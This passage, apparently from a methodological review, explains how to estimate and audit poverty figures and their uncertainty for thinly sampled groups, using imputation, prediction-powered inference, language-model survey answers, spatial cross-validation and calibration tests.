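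total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average variance within the files, and B is the variance of the estimates between them. The 1/m term accounts for the limited number of rounds. In the example, W is 6.25 and B is about 4.2. With 20 rounds, the total variance is 10.6 and the margin is 6.4 points.

Rubin's rule cannot detect an error that every round shares. If the 40 silent households are 10 points poorer than the model predicts, the group's average is about 4 points too high in every file. Because this error is the same in every file, B doesn't change, and the interval contains the truth about 77% of the time. If the office had imputed the whole group, the average would be 10 points too high. Such errors can easily arise when the model has no term for the group and so applies everyone else's return to schooling to its members.

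### Predicting consumption from one survey to another

Dang, Kilic and Abanokova (2026), in *Disaggregating Imputed Poverty Estimates by Population Groups*, tested whether survey-to-survey models are accurate within groups. They used 18 surveys from Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Viet Nam that recorded consumption. They imputed consumption in a target survey as if it were unmeasured, then compared the resulting poverty rates with those from actual consumption. The groups included the poorest fifth of households by assets, very large households and households whose heads had no schooling.

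The study counted an estimate as accurate if it did not differ significantly from the survey's own rate. With the study's preferred model, which adds food spending to basic household characteristics, 77% of the group estimates passed, compared with an average of 55% across all nine models. If the test used the usual 5% level, a model with no error of its own should pass about 95% of the time. The preferred model needs data on food spending, which a short survey may not collect.

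This pass rate is a poor measure for thinly sampled groups, because a noisy comparison is easier to pass. One Tanzanian survey, for example, had 60 households with highly educated heads. At a poverty rate of 25%, sampling error alone gives a group that size a margin of 11 percentage points, so an imputed rate that was 10 points off could still pass. For 7,000 households the margin is one point, and an error of two points would fail. This may be why the researchers found no significant relation between a group's sample size and its pass rate.

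Even when the national estimate passed, the predicted pass rates for groups were about 70% to 80%, depending on the size of the survey, so checking the national poverty rate isn't enough. For the smallest target survey, the rates ranged from about 60% for groups defined by wealth, food security or the household head's employment to 80% for groups defined by age. Wealth and food security, two of the weakest categories, matter most to an anti-poverty programme. Dang and colleagues calculate that making up such differences through sample size alone would take roughly 10,000 more households, nearly as many as their largest survey contains.

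Some earlier tests that they review were more encouraging. Imputed poverty rates were close to measured rates for Syrian refugee families of every size in Jordan, and for Venezuelan refugees in Colombia both near the border and elsewhere. But in a study of five countries, Dang and co-authors found that some models worked well only in urban areas or only in rural ones.

Imputation can also fail for different reasons within one country, as *How Survey-to-Survey Imputation Can Fail* found in Sri Lanka. In towns, it failed mainly because the two surveys had different questionnaires. In rural areas and on plantation estates, the variables that the surveys shared did not capture how poverty had changed. Consistent questions could fix the first problem, but the second needs better predictors.

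### Answers generated by a language model

A single wave of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey run by the Pew Research Center, includes about 30 Black Republicans, so the margin of error for a yes-or-no question can be as large as 18 points for this group. A language model can generate 1,000 answers as a Black Republican, for which the usual formula gives a margin of at most 3 points. But that margin measures only how much the generated answers vary, so if the model is 10 points off, generating more answers narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

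In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) compared eight models' answers with real answers from 15 waves of this panel. They examined every group defined by up to three characteristics that had at least 20 respondents. Among real people, the effects of two characteristics roughly added up. For example, if one characteristic put an answer 5 points above the national average and another put it 8 points above, people with both were about 13 points above.

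Given two characteristics, the models mostly used only one. A model that used both should make the errors typical of each characteristic at once. But in 75% to 82% of cases, the generated answers matched the errors for one characteristic alone better than the sum of the two. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 78%. Because of random noise, it would be 40% if that model combined the characteristics perfectly and 84% if it always dropped one, so the result was close to what always dropping one would produce. Larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, and prompts that told a model to use both characteristics didn't help. The models also tended to drop race and religion, which had the strongest relation to opinions among real respondents.

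When a model's answers reflect only one of a group's characteristics, they can exaggerate the effect of that characteristic. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used American and international survey data and found that models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Generated answers for a small group may therefore resemble a stereotype based on one of its characteristics.

Accuracy varies with the group and the question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues found generated answers in Singapore more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025) had better results in Chile, with accuracy above 90% on questions about trust, but quality varied considerably between questions and the match was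 closest for people aged 45 to 59.

Predictions of income are more relevant to poverty than predictions of opinions. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that language models predicted personal income much better when given details about each person beyond demographics, but performance still differed between demographic groups.

Simple alternatives can do better than language models. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that an average of neighbouring countries estimated a European country's typical answers more accurately than any language-model method it tested. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers. In its main tests, every model matched real respondents less well than a baseline that drew the answer to each question independently. A ten-question poverty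 score depends on which answers occur together, so getting these combinations wrong could distort the score even if the average answer to every question were right.

Direct evidence on rural people in poor countries is scarce. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that the internet text used to train language models may under-represent rural and low-income people. It also found that even small, unrepresentative samples of real people often gave more accurate results than generated answers.

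### Correcting the average with a few true answers

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many predictions with a few labels, meaning true outcomes for a sample of the same people. For a group,

group mean = average prediction for all members + average of (true value − prediction) among labelled members

If the labelled members are 10 points poorer than predicted, the analyst lowers the group's average by 10 points. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. The corrected average is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as the labelled members are a random sample of the group.

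With N predictions and n labels, the variance is roughly

(error SD)² / n + (prediction SD)² / N

Suppose an analyst has predictions for 5,000 members of a group, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Treating them as observations gives a margin of 1.96 × 15 / √5,000, or 0.4 points. If 40 members have labels and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 20, the corrected margin is

1.96 × √(20²/40 + 15²/5,000) = 1.96 × √(10 + 0.045) = 6.2 points

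That is about 15 times as wide. Nearly all of the variance comes from the 40 labels, so even 500,000 predictions would leave the margin at 6.2. Halving it would take 160 labels. If the 40 people live in a few villages, the prediction errors for them are probably similar, and the margin should be even wider.

The predictions help a little. If their errors are unrelated to the predicted values, true outcomes have a standard deviation of 25, and the 40 labels alone would give a margin of error of 7.7 points.

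### A separate correction for each group

Many surveys have plenty of labels overall but few from the group of interest. Mozer shows that calculating one correction from all the labels biases the group's estimate by the difference between the group's average error and the overall average error. Adding more labels from the same mix of people does not reduce this bias.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country have labels, including the same 40. The predictions are 10 points too high for the small group and right on average for everyone else. The table shows the results for the small group.

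| Method | Remaining bias in group mean | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 10 points too high | ±0.4 |
| Correction from all 1,000 labels | 9.6 points too high | ±1.3 |
| Correction from the group's 40 labels | none | ±6.2 |
| The group's 40 labels without predictions | none | ±7.7 |

The pooled correction is the better choice when the group's errors are similar to everyone else's. In this example, it gives a smaller typical error if the group's average error is within about 3 points of the overall average. Forty labels cannot reliably show whether it is, because they measure the group's average error only to within about 6 points.

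Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, propose a method that uses other groups' labels to learn how predictions relate to true values, and adjusts the predictions accordingly. It then corrects the result with the small group's own labels, so a poor adjustment widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. In the example, raising the correlation between predictions and outcomes from 0.6 to 0.75 would reduce the margin from 6.2 to about 5.1 points. They prove that the method can improve on an existing one that rescales the predictions only if the relation between predictions and true values is curved, as it could be if a model were accurate for middling households but overestimated the consumption of very poor ones.

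Rescaling gives weak predictions less weight, but it can make estimates worse when labels are few because it estimates how weak the predictions are from those same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that for normally distributed data it beats using the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.16 for 40 labels and 0.35 for ten. They also found that its confidence intervals tend to be too narrow unless the analyst uses one half of the labels to choose the weight and the other half to calculate the mean.

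Training the prediction model on the same labels that later correct it is riskier still. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), nominal 95% intervals from this approach contained the true value about 58% of the time when a tenth of the cases had labels, and 91% when three tenths did. The problem largely disappeared with cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the labelled data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

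### Filling gaps when people choose whether to answer

When people leave questions blank, those who answered are not a random sample. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) adapt the correction to this case in *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys*. They fit one model to predict the outcome and another to predict each person's chance of answering. They then weight the outcome model's error for each respondent by the inverse of that chance, so respondents who resemble nonrespondents count for more. The estimate is accurate in large samples if either model is right, as long as nonresponse depends only on recorded characteristics. If poor families hide their income for reasons the survey doesn't record, the correction won't remove the resulting bias.

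The method was tested on simulated samples of 500 people, half of whom answered. In the hardest setting, with boosted trees for both models, nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean 75.1% of the time without cross-fitting and 97.4% with it. But cross-fitting also made the typical error about 2.6 times as large, because boosted trees predicted poorly from so little data. A combination of several simpler methods reached 95.4% coverage with cross-fitting and lost almost no accuracy.

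Survey offices usually publish one file that people use for many purposes. Dagdoug and Haziza therefore add a constant to all the imputed values so that the file reproduces the corrected national mean. They note that this does not guarantee correct provincial means. If respondents in one province were 8 points poorer than predicted and the national correction is only 1 point, the province's imputed values will remain too high. To fix this, they adjust each province's imputed values using the errors of its own respondents.

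That takes the same kind of data as any other group correction, and the correction for a province with five respondents would be very noisy. The simulations covered only national means, so they do not show how often the intervals would contain the true value for such a province. The office also has to choose the groups in advance and should normally include them in both models. A researcher who later uses the file to study widows in one district may get a biased estimate, even though the national and provincial figures are sound.

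## What should estimates for thinly sampled groups be checked against?

To measure coverage, an auditor needs accurate reference values from cases the model has not used. These are scarce for thinly sampled groups, because the survey's direct estimates are least precise for them and most test cases come from places that interviewers managed to reach. Both problems can lead an auditor to reject sound intervals or accept bad ones.

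### When the reference is noisy

Suppose a model's 95% intervals for district poverty rates are plus or minus 10 points, and that this width is exactly right. The model's standard error is then 10 / 1.96, or 5.1 points. An auditor without a census compares each interval with a direct estimate from a separate survey, which has a standard error of 8 points. The gap between the two figures contains both errors, so if they are independent its standard deviation is

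√(5.1² + 8²) = 9.5 points

The interval contains the survey figure only when the gap is below 10 points, which happens about 71% of the time. The auditor would call the model badly overconfident, although the whole shortfall comes from the survey.

In a group with more interviews, where direct estimates have a standard error of 3 points, the same test would give 91%. An auditor comparing the groups would find a 20-point difference in coverage that doesn't exist. Sampling error also lowers R-squared. If true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and a model explains 80% of their variation, its R-squared against survey figures is about 0.75 when those figures have a standard error of 4 points and 0.49 when the standard error is 12 points.

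Noise in the survey figures can also look like a model's pull towards the average. With the same spread of true rates and a survey error of 8 points, districts whose survey figure is 30 points above the mean are on average only about 23 points above it, because sampling error tends to have raised their figures. A perfect model would therefore seem to understate their poverty by nearly 7 points. An auditor should not use the same noisy figures both to pick out the poorest districts and to check the estimates for them.

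The error runs the other way when the model has already used the direct survey estimate, because checking against that estimate then makes the intervals look more reliable than they are. Suppose a Fay-Herriot model has area effects with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the direct estimates have a standard error of 8. The model gives the direct estimate a weight of 0.61, and its 95% interval is plus or minus 12.2 points. The model's estimate has moved most of the way towards the direct estimate, so the interval contains the direct estimate about 99% of the time. If the intervals were a third too narrow, they would contain the truth in only 80% of districts but the direct estimate in 89%.

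### Subtracting the sampling variance

If the reference survey is independent of the model and its figures are right on average, the auditor can remove its noise:

mean squared model error = mean of (survey figure − estimate)² − mean sampling variance

In the first example, the mean squared gap is 90 and the sampling variance is 64. The difference is 26, so the model's correct standard error is √26, or 5.1 points. To check the intervals, the auditor can widen each one to allow for both the model's error and the survey's sampling error, here to plus or minus 1.96 × 9.5, or 18.6 points. About 95% of these wider intervals should contain the survey figure.

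This test is fair but weak. If the model's real standard error were 8 points, its published intervals would contain the truth in only 79% of districts, but the widened intervals would still contain the survey figure in 90%. A small shortfall in coverage against a noisy reference can therefore mean that the model is seriously overconfident.

The result also depends on knowing the sampling variance. If the design effect (Deft) is 1.4, an auditor who ignored clustering would subtract 33 instead of 64 and put the model's error at 7.6 points, making a sound model look overconfident. When the estimated variance is zero, one remedy is to replace each rate p with the arcsine of √p, as Tzavidis and colleagues describe for Fay-Herriot models. The sampling variance is then approximately 1 / (4ñ), where ñ is the number of independent interviews that would be equally informative, and it cannot be zero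 because it no longer depends on the observed rate.

Analysts can also reduce the noise by comparing larger areas. Tzavidis and colleagues checked their Mozambican estimates against direct estimates for provinces as well as districts, because the provincial figures are reliable enough. This is a good way to find an error that all districts share, but a poor check on district intervals, because independent errors of 8 points in 16 equally populous districts shrink to 2 points in the provincial average.

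### A test of common practice in Mexico

In *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) tested whether the usual check on machine-learning poverty maps, R-squared against direct survey estimates, identifies good maps. They needed exact poverty rates to compare against, so they built a population from Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey, which recorded household income and was large enough to represent single municipalities.

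The researchers treated the survey as if it were a census. *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, which uses the same survey, puts the resulting population at 3.9 million households in 1,865 municipalities. The researchers drew 500 samples from it, estimated municipal poverty rates from each sample and compared them with the rates for the full population. They tried gradient boosting with municipal averages from the census, with publicly available satellite and map data, and with both. For comparison, they used traditional models based on household records or area averages.

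The satellite-based method did worse than the traditional ones, mainly because satellite data predicted poverty poorly. Given the same predictors, machine learning also produced more biased estimates than the traditional methods, particularly for the poorest areas, where many thinly sampled groups live.

In the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, the same researchers object to the usual R-squared because noise in the survey figures distorts it and because it does not detect estimates that are consistently too high or consistently too low. The second objection holds when analysts calculate R-squared as a squared correlation, as many do. Either fault can lead an agency to choose the wrong map.

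The later version was more critical of machine learning than the working paper, in which Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) reported that it could rival traditional methods. Satellite and map data alone gave poor results in both versions, so that finding is firmer. It still comes from one middle-income country, and satellite data may predict poverty better where villages differ more visibly from towns.

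### Censuses and the surveys drawn from them

A census has practically no sampling error, so it can show how far the estimate for a single small area is from the truth. But few censuses record consumption, and many are old. If poverty in a district fell by 8 points after the census, a correct current estimate will look 8 points too low. Censuses can also undercount the people surveys miss, such as herders and residents of informal settlements.

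When a census lacks consumption data, researchers often compare a satellite-based map with one that combines the census and a survey. *How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?* (van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2024) did this for Malawi. The two maps showed the same broad geography of poverty, but the satellite-based one was less reliable for specific small areas. In Burkina Faso, Edochie and colleagues found that satellite-based estimates agreed closely with census-based ones in sampled areas but only moderately in non-sampled ones. Some of the agreement in sampled areas may arise because both sets of estimates use the same interviews, so the results for non-sampled areas are the better guide.

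Coverage tests that draw artificial surveys from a census are informative only if those surveys resemble real ones. Garcia Rojas (2025), in *Asset-wealth and malnutrition estimations in Lao PDR*, closely copied the design of the country's 2017 DHS. She drew 100 surveys from the 2015 census, each with 23,400 households in 1,170 villages and at least 1,100 households per province. Models that used only satellite and map data did worse than models that used census averages, and they did better in towns than in the countryside.

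Even a careful simulation of a survey leaves out some of the problems of a real one. Garcia Rojas drew households from the census, whereas real survey teams make a new list in each village, and her simulated households never refused to answer. If poor families in remote villages are often away when interviewers call, such a simulation will not show the resulting bias. Researchers can add this kind of bias deliberately, as Dang and colleagues did when they left out nearly all of the poorest third of places.

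How survey weights are handled also affects the result. Dang and colleagues found that, in Mexico, applying the weights without rescaling them greatly reduced the accuracy of linear models and distorted comparisons between methods. An auditor should therefore test the procedure exactly as the agency runs it, including how it handles weights.

### A fresh survey in the group

Only new interviews can show whether estimates are right today for people whom earlier surveys skipped. The auditor should draw places at random from the whole group, with known chances of selection, and ask the same questions as the survey that trained the model. Otherwise, differences between questionnaires will look like model errors. Visiting only the places the map shows as poorest would be cheaper, but it could not reveal poor villages that the map shows as rich.

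The modellers should not see the new data until they have fixed their estimates and intervals. Because each place will still have few interviews, the auditor must allow for sampling variance in the new data too. The number of places needed depends on how large a fault the audit must detect (see the next section).

### Which cases to hold out

When new interviews are too expensive, auditors can test the model on held-out parts of the existing survey. What they hold out determines which use of the map the test simulates.

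| What the auditor holds out | Use of the map that this imitates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | Filling gaps between surveyed villages | Test villages often have surveyed neighbours |
| Blocks of neighbouring clusters | Estimating for districts that got no cluster by chance | Results depend on the size of the blocks |
| One whole region at a time | Estimating for a province that interviewers could not enter | Few regions, so the result is noisy |
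| One whole country at a time | Estimating for a country with no usable survey | Ignores local data where a survey exists |

Morlighem, Nnanatu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial interpolation of health and demographic variables*, randomly split the 400 clusters in a 2017 survey of Senegal, training several models on 80% of them and testing on the rest. The best model explained 86% of the variation in wealth. Without any predictors, kriging, which averages the values of surrounding clusters, explained 58% of the variation in wealth and 70% of the variation in indoor insecticide spraying. Nearby surveyed clusters therefore provide a lot of information, which a model cannot use in a district far from any interview.

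Suppose a model's errors have a local part with a standard deviation of 8 points and a regional part with a standard deviation of 6. If surveyed neighbours let the model learn the regional part, errors measured on a random split will have a standard deviation of 8 points, giving 95% intervals of plus or minus 15.7. In a region with no survey, the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so those intervals contain the truth only 88% of the time. Holding out whole regions would give intervals of plus or minus 19.6, which are right for unsurveyed regions but too wide for surveyed ones, where they contain the truth 99% of the time.

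### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Cross-validation repeats the split so that every case serves once as a test case. In spatial cross-validation, the auditor keeps the test cases away from the training cases, usually by holding out geographic blocks. Researchers who map forests and soils have argued for years about whether this is the right approach.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) made a strong case for spatial validation, which tests a model on areas held out of training, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They mapped forest biomass in central Africa using inventory data on 11.8 million trees. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation under random cross-validation, but almost none under spatial validation. David Roberts and colleagues argued in 2017 that holding out blocks of data is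 nearly always better when the aim is to predict for new places or conditions. They also warned that this can remove whole types of place from the training data, which makes the errors look too large if the aim is only to fill gaps between sampled places.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject this reasoning. If every location has a known chance of selection, a weighted average of the errors at sampled locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, even when nearby locations are similar. In their biomass experiment, random cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation, but both did badly when the data were strongly clustered. They recommend checking maps against a new probability sample instead. In a lecture described by ISRIC, a soil-data institute, one of these researchers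 acknowledged that such a sample is often too expensive.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over the whole map, while a test on blocks measures how well a model does far from its data. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on European maps of biomass and soil carbon. Random cross-validation suited evenly spread data. Giving more weight to errors in sparsely sampled areas worked better for moderately clustered data. Holding out blocks came closest to the true error only when the data were so clustered that the model had to extrapolate over large parts of the map, and even then it was biased.

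The argument of Wadoux and colleagues fits household surveys better than most environmental data, because survey planners draw clusters with known probabilities. Random cross-validation with survey weights should therefore give a reasonable estimate of the national average error. It cannot estimate the error for a province that planners excluded, because villages there had no chance of selection. To check estimates for that province, the auditor should hold out whole regions, ideally ones that resemble it. To check estimates for districts without interviews, the auditor can hold out all the clusters in a sampled district together.

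### Where a model may be applied

Some places are so unlike the training data that no held-out case can stand in for them. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to find these places by estimating the "area of applicability", the area where the average error from cross-validation should hold.

1. The analyst puts all predictors on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter more in the model.
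2. For each place on the map, the software measures the distance to the most similar training place. This is a distance between predictor values, so two villages 500 km apart can be close.
3. It divides this distance by the average distance between training places, which gives a dissimilarity index.
4. It calculates the same index for each training place, using only training places from other cross-validation folds. The largest value, leaving out outliers, becomes the threshold, and any place above it is outside the area.

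For example, if training villages are on average 2.0 units apart and a desert settlement is 1.4 units from the most similar one, its index is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.4, the settlement is outside the area, and the model's reported accuracy does not apply to it. A single training village, perhaps an unusual one, can be enough to put a place inside the area, so the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts how many training places are within the threshold.

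An auditor can report what share of the group's villages lie outside the area without any survey data from the group. But this check covers only the predictors, so a herding village whose wealth is in cattle could be inside the area and still have an estimate that is far too low. The threshold also depends on the cross-validation design. Holding out distant blocks usually raises it, so more places fall inside the area, but the analyst then usually reports a larger error for them.

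### Which test exposes which failure

| Hidden failure | Why the usual checks miss it | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals are too narrow for a small group | Good coverage elsewhere raises the average | Coverage within the group, allowing for sampling variance |
| Estimates for a group are all too high or too low | Rank correlation ignores levels | Average error, and a count of misses above and below the interval |
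| The poorest places look too rich | Errors average zero across the map | Errors by true wealth, in a census or simulated surveys |
| The map mainly separates towns from villages | National R-squared is high | Accuracy among villages alone and among towns alone |
| The model omits errors that a whole area shares | Household and cluster errors look reasonable | Coverage of area averages in surveys drawn from a census |
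| Errors are larger in districts without interviews | All test cases come from surveyed districts | Holding out all clusters in a district |
| A relationship fails in a region that surveys skipped | Test cases have surveyed neighbours | Holding out whole regions, then a fresh survey |
| Places are unlike any in the training data | The model still gives an estimate and an interval | The dissimilarity index |
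| Census predictors are out of date | The model fits the survey well | Provincial averages against current direct estimates |
| Women are poorer than the men they live with | Everyone in a household has the same figure | Consumption or nutrition measured for each person |

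## How can calibration be tested when a group has few observations?

A few dozen independent cases are enough to reveal serious miscalibration in one group, but far too few to show that its intervals are well calibrated. Comparing many small groups is harder, because some will look miscalibrated by chance, and some of the usual corrections for chance can hide a group whose intervals have poor coverage.

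A case here is one interval checked against one reference value, usually for a village or a district. Interviewing more households in the same village makes the reference value more accurate but does not add a case. The arithmetic below assumes exact reference values. As the previous section showed, noise in those values weakens every test.

### How many cases a group needs

With n independent cases and true coverage p, measured coverage has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% coverage and 32 cases, that is 5.3 percentage points. If 29 of the 32 intervals contain the truth (91%), the exact 95% confidence interval for the group's true coverage runs from 75% to 98%. Adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error is unreliable with so few cases, so *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) switches to Bayesian intervals for small groups.

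To tell a nominal coverage p₀ from an actual coverage p₁, an auditor needs about

n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

cases. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fault. For nominal 90% intervals:

| Actual coverage | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 316 |
| 80% | 85 |
| 75% | 40 |
| 70% | 24 |

An auditor with 32 cases might flag a group if seven or more of its 90% intervals miss the true value. This rule would wrongly flag a group with well-calibrated intervals about 4% of the time. It would catch a group 89% of the time if its actual coverage is 70%, but only 46% of the time if its coverage is 80%.

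Showing that a group's intervals are sound takes much more data. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, a paper on auditing AI systems, deVadoss (2026) certifies a system only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is below the tolerated rate. Under that rule, an auditor who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% needs 29 cases without a miss. Intervals with 95% coverage would go 29 cases without a miss only 23% of the time, even though they exceed the requirement.

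Clustering raises these numbers because, if a model misjudges a district, its intervals may fail in most of the villages there. With m test villages per district and a correlation ρ between misses in the same district, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. For five villages per district and a correlation of 0.3, that means 187 villages instead of 85. Unequal survey weights raise the number further, because n weighted cases carry about as much information as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) equally weighted ones. If half the villages have four times the weight of the others, 100 villages count as about 74, and the auditor needs 254 instead of 187.

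The cases used to test a group's calibration must come from the group itself. deVadoss shows that if an audit samples groups in proportion to their size, the total sample needed to get a fixed number of cases from one group is inversely proportional to that group's share. For a group with 2% of the villages, getting 85 cases requires auditing about 4,250 villages. Drawing 85 villages directly from the group requires far fewer audits.

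Drawing simulated surveys from a census only partly makes up for having few observations. A hundred surveys give 2,000 intervals for a group of 20 districts, but a model tends to make similar errors in the same district each time. The test therefore measures how well the intervals perform in those 20 districts much more precisely than how well they would perform in similar districts elsewhere.

### Why the largest gap is inflated

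Auditors often summarise group differences as the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups. Suppose a model's intervals have exactly 90% coverage in each of 12 groups, and the auditor tests 100 independent cases from each. Each group's measured coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 12 draws from a bell curve are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is 9.8 points even though the true gap is zero.

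The gap expected by chance is about 17 points with 32 cases per group and about 5 with 400. It also grows with the number of groups, reaching 13.5 points for 50 groups of 100 cases. Chance could therefore explain much of the 13.5-point gap that Rafe and Das found among 12 groups of survey respondents.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summaries of group differences that they examined, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean. Only the variance has a simple correction:

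variance of true coverage = variance of measured coverage − average sampling variance

If the measured coverages of the 12 groups have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the corrected variance is 20.25 − 9 = 11.25, which puts the true standard deviation at about 3.4 points.

Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, are misleading for the variance in a model's performance across groups unless they are corrected, because each resample adds a second dose of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups that a model served equally well. Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the researchers subtracted the sampling variance once. Subtracting both doses of noise raised coverage to over 99%, and to between 93% and 95% when the groups really differed. For a model that predicted which Americans had high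 incomes, the uncorrected intervals suggested that its success in identifying high earners differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Separating real gaps from chance

The simplest remedy is to simulate perfect calibration. For each group, the auditor randomly draws the number of intervals that contain the true value, using a 90% chance per case and the group's number of cases, adjusted for clustering and weights. The auditor then records the largest gap between any two groups' coverage rates and repeats the simulation 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. With 12 groups of 100 cases, about 5% of simulated gaps exceed 14 points, so an observed gap of 13 points would be weak evidence of a real difference.

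This comparison shows whether any group differs, but not which one. Testing the 12 groups separately at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if all are well calibrated. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, keeps that chance to at most 5%. Telling 80% from 90% coverage then takes 143 cases per group instead of 85, and 175 if there are 50 groups. The required sample therefore grows slowly with the number of groups, but finding 143 cases in the smallest group is difficult.

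*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers two procedures that also handle overlapping groups. One certifies groups by giving each a lower limit on coverage, with all the limits holding at once at a stated confidence. For each resample of the test data, the software recalculates every group's coverage and records the largest scaled deviation. With 4,000 simulated cases spread over a range of length 5, Cherian and Candès had 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every stretch of length 1.

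The other procedure flags groups that appear to be treated badly and limits the expected share of those flags that are wrong. Cherian and Candès applied it to a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 defendants in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, and limited the expected share of wrong flags to about 10%.

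The certification method is of little use for thinly sampled groups. Below a size that the auditor chooses, such as 1% of the test data, halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide, whereas ordinary sampling error would make it 1.4 times as wide. The method also assumes that cases are independent, so an auditor of survey data should resample whole clusters or districts.

### Pooling the results of an audit

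Another remedy is to estimate the coverage of all groups together. A hierarchical model treats the groups' true coverages as draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For a group with measured coverage c and standard error s,

pooled coverage = B × c + (1 − B) × μ, with B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The Fay-Herriot formula can be applied to the audit instead of the poverty rates. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), which studies health data, uses partial pooling because separate estimates for small groups exaggerate the differences between them.

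If μ = 90%, τ = 3 points and a group has 32 cases, B is about 0.24. If 26 of the group's intervals contain the truth, its measured coverage is 81% and its pooled coverage is 88%. That correction is sensible if the group's low coverage was due to chance.

But suppose only 22 of the 32 intervals contain the truth, or 69%. Well-calibrated intervals would do this badly in less than one audit in a thousand, yet the pooled estimate is 85%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 90%. Most of the evidence for τ comes from large groups, so if those are all well covered, the model gives very poor coverage in any group a low probability. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found a similar pull in a hierarchical model's estimates of school test scores for small groups of students. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing from other data without erasing rare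 groups as an open problem in the field.

An auditor can reduce the distortion from pooling by including group characteristics such as remoteness in the model, so that a remote group's estimate moves towards the average for remote groups rather than all groups. Pooled estimates are best for comparing many groups. To protect a particular group, the auditor should also publish its raw count of misses and an exact test.

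### Multicalibration

A coverage test checks one stated probability, such as 90%, but some models give each household its own probability of being poor. These probabilities are calibrated if 30% of the households given a 30% probability are poor, and likewise for every other probability. As with coverage, good overall calibration can hide errors in a small group. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap.

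To measure it, the auditor sorts the stated probabilities into bins. Let y be 1 if the household is poor and 0 if not, p its stated probability, n the number of households in the test and s_g the share of them in group g. For group g and bin b,

m_gb = (1/n) × sum of (y − p) over households in both g and b

multicalibration error = largest |m_gb| over all groups and bins

worst-group calibration error = largest value over all groups of (1/s_g) × (sum of |m_gb| over the bins)

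Futami and Ishida (2026) report both in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* because the multicalibration error is not divided by the group's size. A small group can therefore have a large error for its own members and still contribute little to m_gb.

The same formulas work for intervals if y is 1 when the interval contains the true value and p is 0.9 for every case. All cases then fall in one bin, so the multicalibration error becomes the group's share times its coverage gap, and the worst-group error becomes the gap itself.

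Dividing by size creates the opposite problem, since the largest gap usually occurs by chance in a tiny group. A compromise is to divide the gap by the standard error it would have under perfect calibration. The table shows three groups from a test of 10,000 nominal 90% intervals.

| Group | Cases | Measured coverage | Share × gap (points) | Gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
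| Farming villages | 6,000 | 89% | **0.60** | 1 | 2.6 |
| Herding settlements | 200 | 82% | 0.16 | 8 | **3.8** |
| Island hamlets | 10 | 70% | 0.02 | **20** | 2.1 |

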